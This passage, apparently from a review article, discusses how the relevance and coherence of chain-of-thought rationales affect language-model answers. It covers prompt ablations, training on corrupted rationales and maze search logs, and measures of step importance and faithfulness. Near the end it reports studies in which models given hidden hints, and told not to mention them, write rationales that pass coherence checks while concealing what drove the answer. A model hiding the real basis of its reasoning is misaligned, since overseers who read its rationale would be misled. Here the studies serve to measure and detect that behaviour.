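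Removing coherence or relevance lowered scores much more. Without relevance, the model did worse on GSM8K than with no rationale. Relevance mattered more than order for numbers, but less for wording. The differences on Bamboogle were mostly smaller, and many are uncertain because it has 125 questions, but removing relevance still lowered the score by 21 points.

Prompts whose examples lacked relevance or coherence also changed what the model wrote. Query coverage was about 80% in most conditions but below 60% when the examples had irrelevant numbers. Wang and colleagues read 20 GSM8K rationales from the condition without relevance and found 15 to be irrelevant, many of them about stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. When the wording of the examples was shuffled, 14 of 20 rationales were incoherent.

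These counts allow a rough estimate of how often the bad rationales led to right answers. If a quarter of the rationales stayed relevant and were right at the usual rate of 48.5%, and the irrelevant ones were never right, accuracy would be about 12%, close to the actual 11.0%. The same calculation for shuffled wording gives about 15%, but the actual accuracy was 25.8%, so some incoherent rationales probably still ended in right answers. Samples of 20 are too small for a precise estimate, but the difference is plausible because a rationale with its steps out of order may still contain the right numbers, unlike one that has strayed from the question to cats and dogs.

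The experiment does not show directly that relevant output causes right answers. Wang and colleagues changed the prompt, which could affect the answer independently of the rationale. The examples with irrelevant numbers also end in wrong answers, such as 21 for the question about Leah's chocolates, while the shuffled examples keep the correct answer, 39. Some of the damage attributed to irrelevance may therefore come from the wrong answers.

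### The effect in other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with text-davinci-003, with Google's PaLM, and with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on rationales for both kinds of task. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K:

| Examples in the prompt | PaLM | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Sound rationales | 37.0 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
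| Invalid reasoning | 31.8 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Shuffled numbers | 33.5 | 50.4 | 65.8 |
| Shuffled wording | 21.9 | 41.9 | 63.9 |
| No coherence | 24.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 21.2 | 47.2 | 64.6 |
| Irrelevant wording | 20.4 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| No relevance | 16.4 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Text-davinci-003 kept most of the benefit when the examples had either relevant numbers or relevant wording, but its accuracy collapsed when they had neither. On Bamboogle, which was easier for this model, removing relevance lowered its score only from 59.5 to 49.0. PaLM's results on Bamboogle reversed one of the earlier findings. Shuffling the entities lowered its score from 54.8 to 25.7, while irrelevant entities lowered it only to 47.7. Which property matters more therefore depends on the model and the task.

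The content of the examples made almost no difference to Flan-PaLM's performance on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason during training and that examples mainly show them what the output should look like. If a model has already learned that format, bad examples can have little effect.

Flan-PaLM's intermediate numbers matched the reference solutions about equally well in every condition, with F1 scores between 71.6 and 73.0. Because the bad examples no longer made its rationales worse, the experiment could not show whether the relevance and coherence of those rationales still mattered.

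Current reasoning models don't need worked examples, which can even hurt them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that copied steps from an example because it resembled the question. The example and the question both used the digits 1 to 8, but the example asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and the question was about divisibility by 22. The model borrowed the idea of two groups that each sum to about 18 and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both sum to 18. If the number uses each digit once, that conclusion is true, because no other split satisfies the rule for divisibility by 11. But the model took it from a different problem instead of deriving it. A coherence test should check where the 18 came from, because a fact check would pass this step.

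### Spoiled rationales in training

Training can change a model's habits more than a few examples in a prompt. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long rationales with correct answers, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They also trained separate copies on spoiled versions. The scores below are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

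| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct rationales | 66.3 |
| Rationales with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with ones from other problems | 44.5 |

The last three rows are for changes to every step of the reasoning, but each rationale still ended with an intact written solution.

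Training on wrong answers did little harm, and most of the 3.2-point loss came from three of the 30 AIME problems. Shuffling the steps in the training examples removed the entire benefit of training, even though every step was still about the right problem. The model also reproduced this fault in its own responses, more than 92% of which began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

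Of these changes, replacing the steps with ones from many different problems comes closest to testing relevance, and it left the model 12 points worse than before training. But those steps also don't follow from one another, so the drop could come from the loss of relevance, the loss of coherence, or both.

With 70% of digits randomized, only about one two-digit number in seven would stay the same, so a program that traces operands would flag almost every calculation. Yet the model kept more than half of the benefit of training. A rationale can therefore do badly on the numerical tests described earlier and still be useful as training data, up to a point. Li and colleagues count randomizing digits as a change to the content of steps, not to the structure that connects them.

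In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, which they used because a program can check every step. Each rationale was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered and the cells it finished with on the way to the goal. One group of models got the correct logs and another got logs from other mazes, but the correct path always followed the log. By the definitions used here, the swapped logs are coherent but irrelevant.

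| Trained on | Tested on | Path only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mazes without loops | the same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| mazes without loops | caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| mazes with random walls | the same kind | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| mazes with random walls | caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, but in these tests they found the right path at least as often as the models trained on correct logs. Those trained on correct logs also sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid log. In a smaller experiment, 87.9% of right answers came with a valid log on mazes of familiar difficulty, compared with 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

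Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the logs either. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs of mazes with random walls from 56.2% to 89.1% on such mazes, but the share of right answers with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

### Where the training studies agree and conflict

In both studies, models learned from rationales that contained mistakes. The results on relevance seem to conflict, because steps from other problems hurt the model in one study and helped in the other. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems in a single rationale, while each swapped maze log used by Valmeekam and colleagues recorded one consistent search. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped logs in the same training set, accuracy fell at first, then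 recovered as the share of swapped logs grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

Pretraining may be another reason. The maze models started with no knowledge of language, whereas Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already learned how a mathematical argument usually goes. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a pretrained model too, Qwen3-8B, using 50,000 mazes with logs in plain English:

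| Qwen3-8B trained on | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct logs | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped logs | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with their main ones, because the model trained on swapped logs did far better than the untrained model. But training on the path alone did as well or better, so the swapped logs added nothing on these mazes. Correct logs added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors, which suggests that relevance can matter when a pretrained model learns from rationales, but they did not help in the caves.

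Valmeekam and colleagues say that a 2026 companion study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati found results similar to their main ones for pretrained models in question answering. Even so, results from mazes are weak evidence about how relevance affects word problems. The path through a maze can be computed from the maze alone, and a model trained on half a million mazes can learn to compute it whatever the log contains.

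### How a rationale can help without being read as English

These results may occur because a model uses its rationale differently from the way a reader does. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation from one cycle to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. In Leah's problem, a model could use the written 74 as a stored value without relying on the sentence around it.

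*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in rationales had little effect on performance in tasks such as multiplication. But multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so a number's position can show what it is for. In a word problem, the wording has to show this, which may be why shuffling the wording lowered performance more than shuffling the numbers in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

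A model can also go back to the question instead of relying on the step it has just written. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, analyze this mathematically for a very simple transformer. Its prompt contains $D$ examples, each with $d$ input numbers $x_i$, an intermediate result $z_i$ and a final result $y_i$, which is $z_i$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Given new inputs $x$, the model first estimates the intermediate result, $\hat z$, and then predicts the final one:

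$$\hat y = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} y_i\left[(1-w)\,x_i^{\top}x + w\,z_i\hat z\right], \qquad w = \frac{(d-1)\sigma^2-2}{(d-1)\sigma^2+2}$$

Here $w$ is the best weight to put on the intermediate result, and the remaining weight goes to the original inputs. With five inputs and a noise variance of 1, $w$ is 1/3. The avoidable part of the expected error is about 13/$D$ for a model that sees only the intermediate results at this stage, and using the original inputs as well lowers it to 10.3/$D$.

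Cui and colleagues call this "coherent" reasoning, by which they mean that the model can use all the earlier text, not that the steps are in order. The model can correct for a bad intermediate result by going back to the inputs. The answer therefore depends only partly on the step before it, so a rationale can contain a mistake that doesn't carry over to the answer.

They also prove that noise in the examples' intermediate results hurts predictions more than noise in the final results. This fits the finding that text-davinci-002 lost nine points with invalid examples, nearly all of which still ended in the right answer. The comparison is loose, though, because the transformer in the proof has to learn the rule from the examples, while a language model can already add.

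### Whether important steps look important

If a reader could tell which steps matter by reading them, a judge's opinion of a step would also say something about the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tests this on mathematics problems by measuring each step's advantage:

$$\text{advantage of step } k = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,k) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,k-1)$$

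The answer here is the model's original answer, right or wrong. To estimate each probability, the researchers cut the rationale off at that point, had the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached that answer. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

Such steps made up only about 2% of all steps for Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, and they were hard to recognize. In one rationale, two steps began almost identically, with the model suggesting that it might have made an error. The first had no effect, but the second, in which the model found a sign error, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

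The researchers then asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text, and also trained some models for this task. The scores below summarize precision across all thresholds, so a perfect score would be 1. The ceiling is how well one half of the continuations predicts labels based on the other half:

| | Responses with wrong answers | Responses with right answers |
|---|---|---|
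| Chance | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained models | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Without this training, even the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. The trained models did better when the answer was wrong, possibly because many of the consequential steps in those cases state the final answer, which is easy to spot. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% of the steps they rated most likely to be consequential actually were.

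These results are a good reason not to treat a judge's impression of a step as a measure of its effect, but they don't show that the other 98% of steps are unnecessary. Suppose a model reliably solves Leah's problem. It is already almost certain to reach 39 before it writes 32 + 42 = 74, so that step has an advantage near zero, but the model may still need the 74 to do the subtraction. The paper makes the same point about a logical expression whose parts a model must evaluate, where a step can be logically necessary but have no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

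The same caution applies to another finding in the paper. With reasoning mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly at every point from the first step on, up from 24% with it off. The researchers describe the problems in these cases as effectively solved before the response begins. But each continuation includes further reasoning, so the figure shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, not that it could do so without reasoning.

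A hint in the prompt can make the written steps matter less to the answer. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint at the answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Responses in both conditions could pass a coherence test.

### Whether the model depends on the steps it appears to use

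Liu and colleagues measured dependence between steps more directly. A language model first identifies which earlier steps support each step, as in the dependency graphs described earlier. Liu and colleagues then compare how the model that wrote the rationale predicts the step's text in three situations: with only the question, with the supporting steps added, and with all the earlier steps added. If $D_2$ is the information gained from the supporting steps and $D_1$ is the further information gained from the rest, then

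$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

In Leah's problem, the step that derives 74 supports the final subtraction. If the line about what each sister had at first also helps predict the subtraction, that help counts toward $D_1$.

For Qwen3-30B, the score was 17.7% on MATH, 19.7% on Omni-MATH-2 and 26.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. For the final answer alone, the score was between 2.9% and 5.5%. Most of the measured dependence therefore followed the connections a reader would see. The rest is not necessarily hidden reasoning, because an earlier line can make a later one more predictable just by introducing words that the later one uses.

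To check the measure, Liu and colleagues gave the model private hints and told it not to mention them. The scores are percentages:

| Dataset | Answer score, no hint | Answer score, answer supplied | Whole-rationale score, no hint | Whole-rationale score, outline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.5 | 7.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

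All the scores moved in the expected direction, but most of the changes are too small to tell whether a particular rationale conceals a hint. The formula also leaves out whatever the model gets from the question or its memory. If a model had memorized the answer 39, its rationale might contribute almost nothing to the answer, but the score would measure only how that small contribution was divided.

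Uncertainty about the final answer's wording tended to be greater when unfaithfulness at that answer was higher, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right. Removing the steps that didn't lead to the answer and generating the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. It is therefore reasonable to score the steps that lead to the answer separately, at least for short rationales like these, which averaged several hundred tokens.

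These findings don't contradict *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, because a step can draw on exactly the earlier steps it appears to use and still have no effect on which answer the model reaches.

### Inferences from a pass and from a fail

If a solution passes tests for both relevance and coherence, that is modest evidence that its answer is right. In Do and colleagues' small sample of solutions with an invalid step, 52% of those that passed both had the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. Because solutions with an invalid step can still pass, these tests can't replace a validity check.

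A failure of relevance is usually a more serious warning than a failure of coherence. If a rationale never uses the people or quantities in the question, there is little reason to trust its answer unless the model has memorized it. A failure of coherence is less conclusive because a model can omit a step or write steps out of order and still calculate correctly. Either failure means that the rationale as written doesn't justify the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

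Neither result shows how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. A right answer after an incoherent rationale is only a reason to investigate further.

To find out whether a model uses a step, a tester has to change the step and let the model continue. If the tester changes the sum in the rationale about Leah to 32 + 42 = 73 and the model then answers 38, it probably used the written number. If it still answers 39 without comment, it may have ignored the step or gone back to the question and added the numbers again. Removing 32 and 42 from the question and repeating the edit would help to distinguish these cases, since the model could then get 39 only from memory or from an earlier line that repeats the two numbers.
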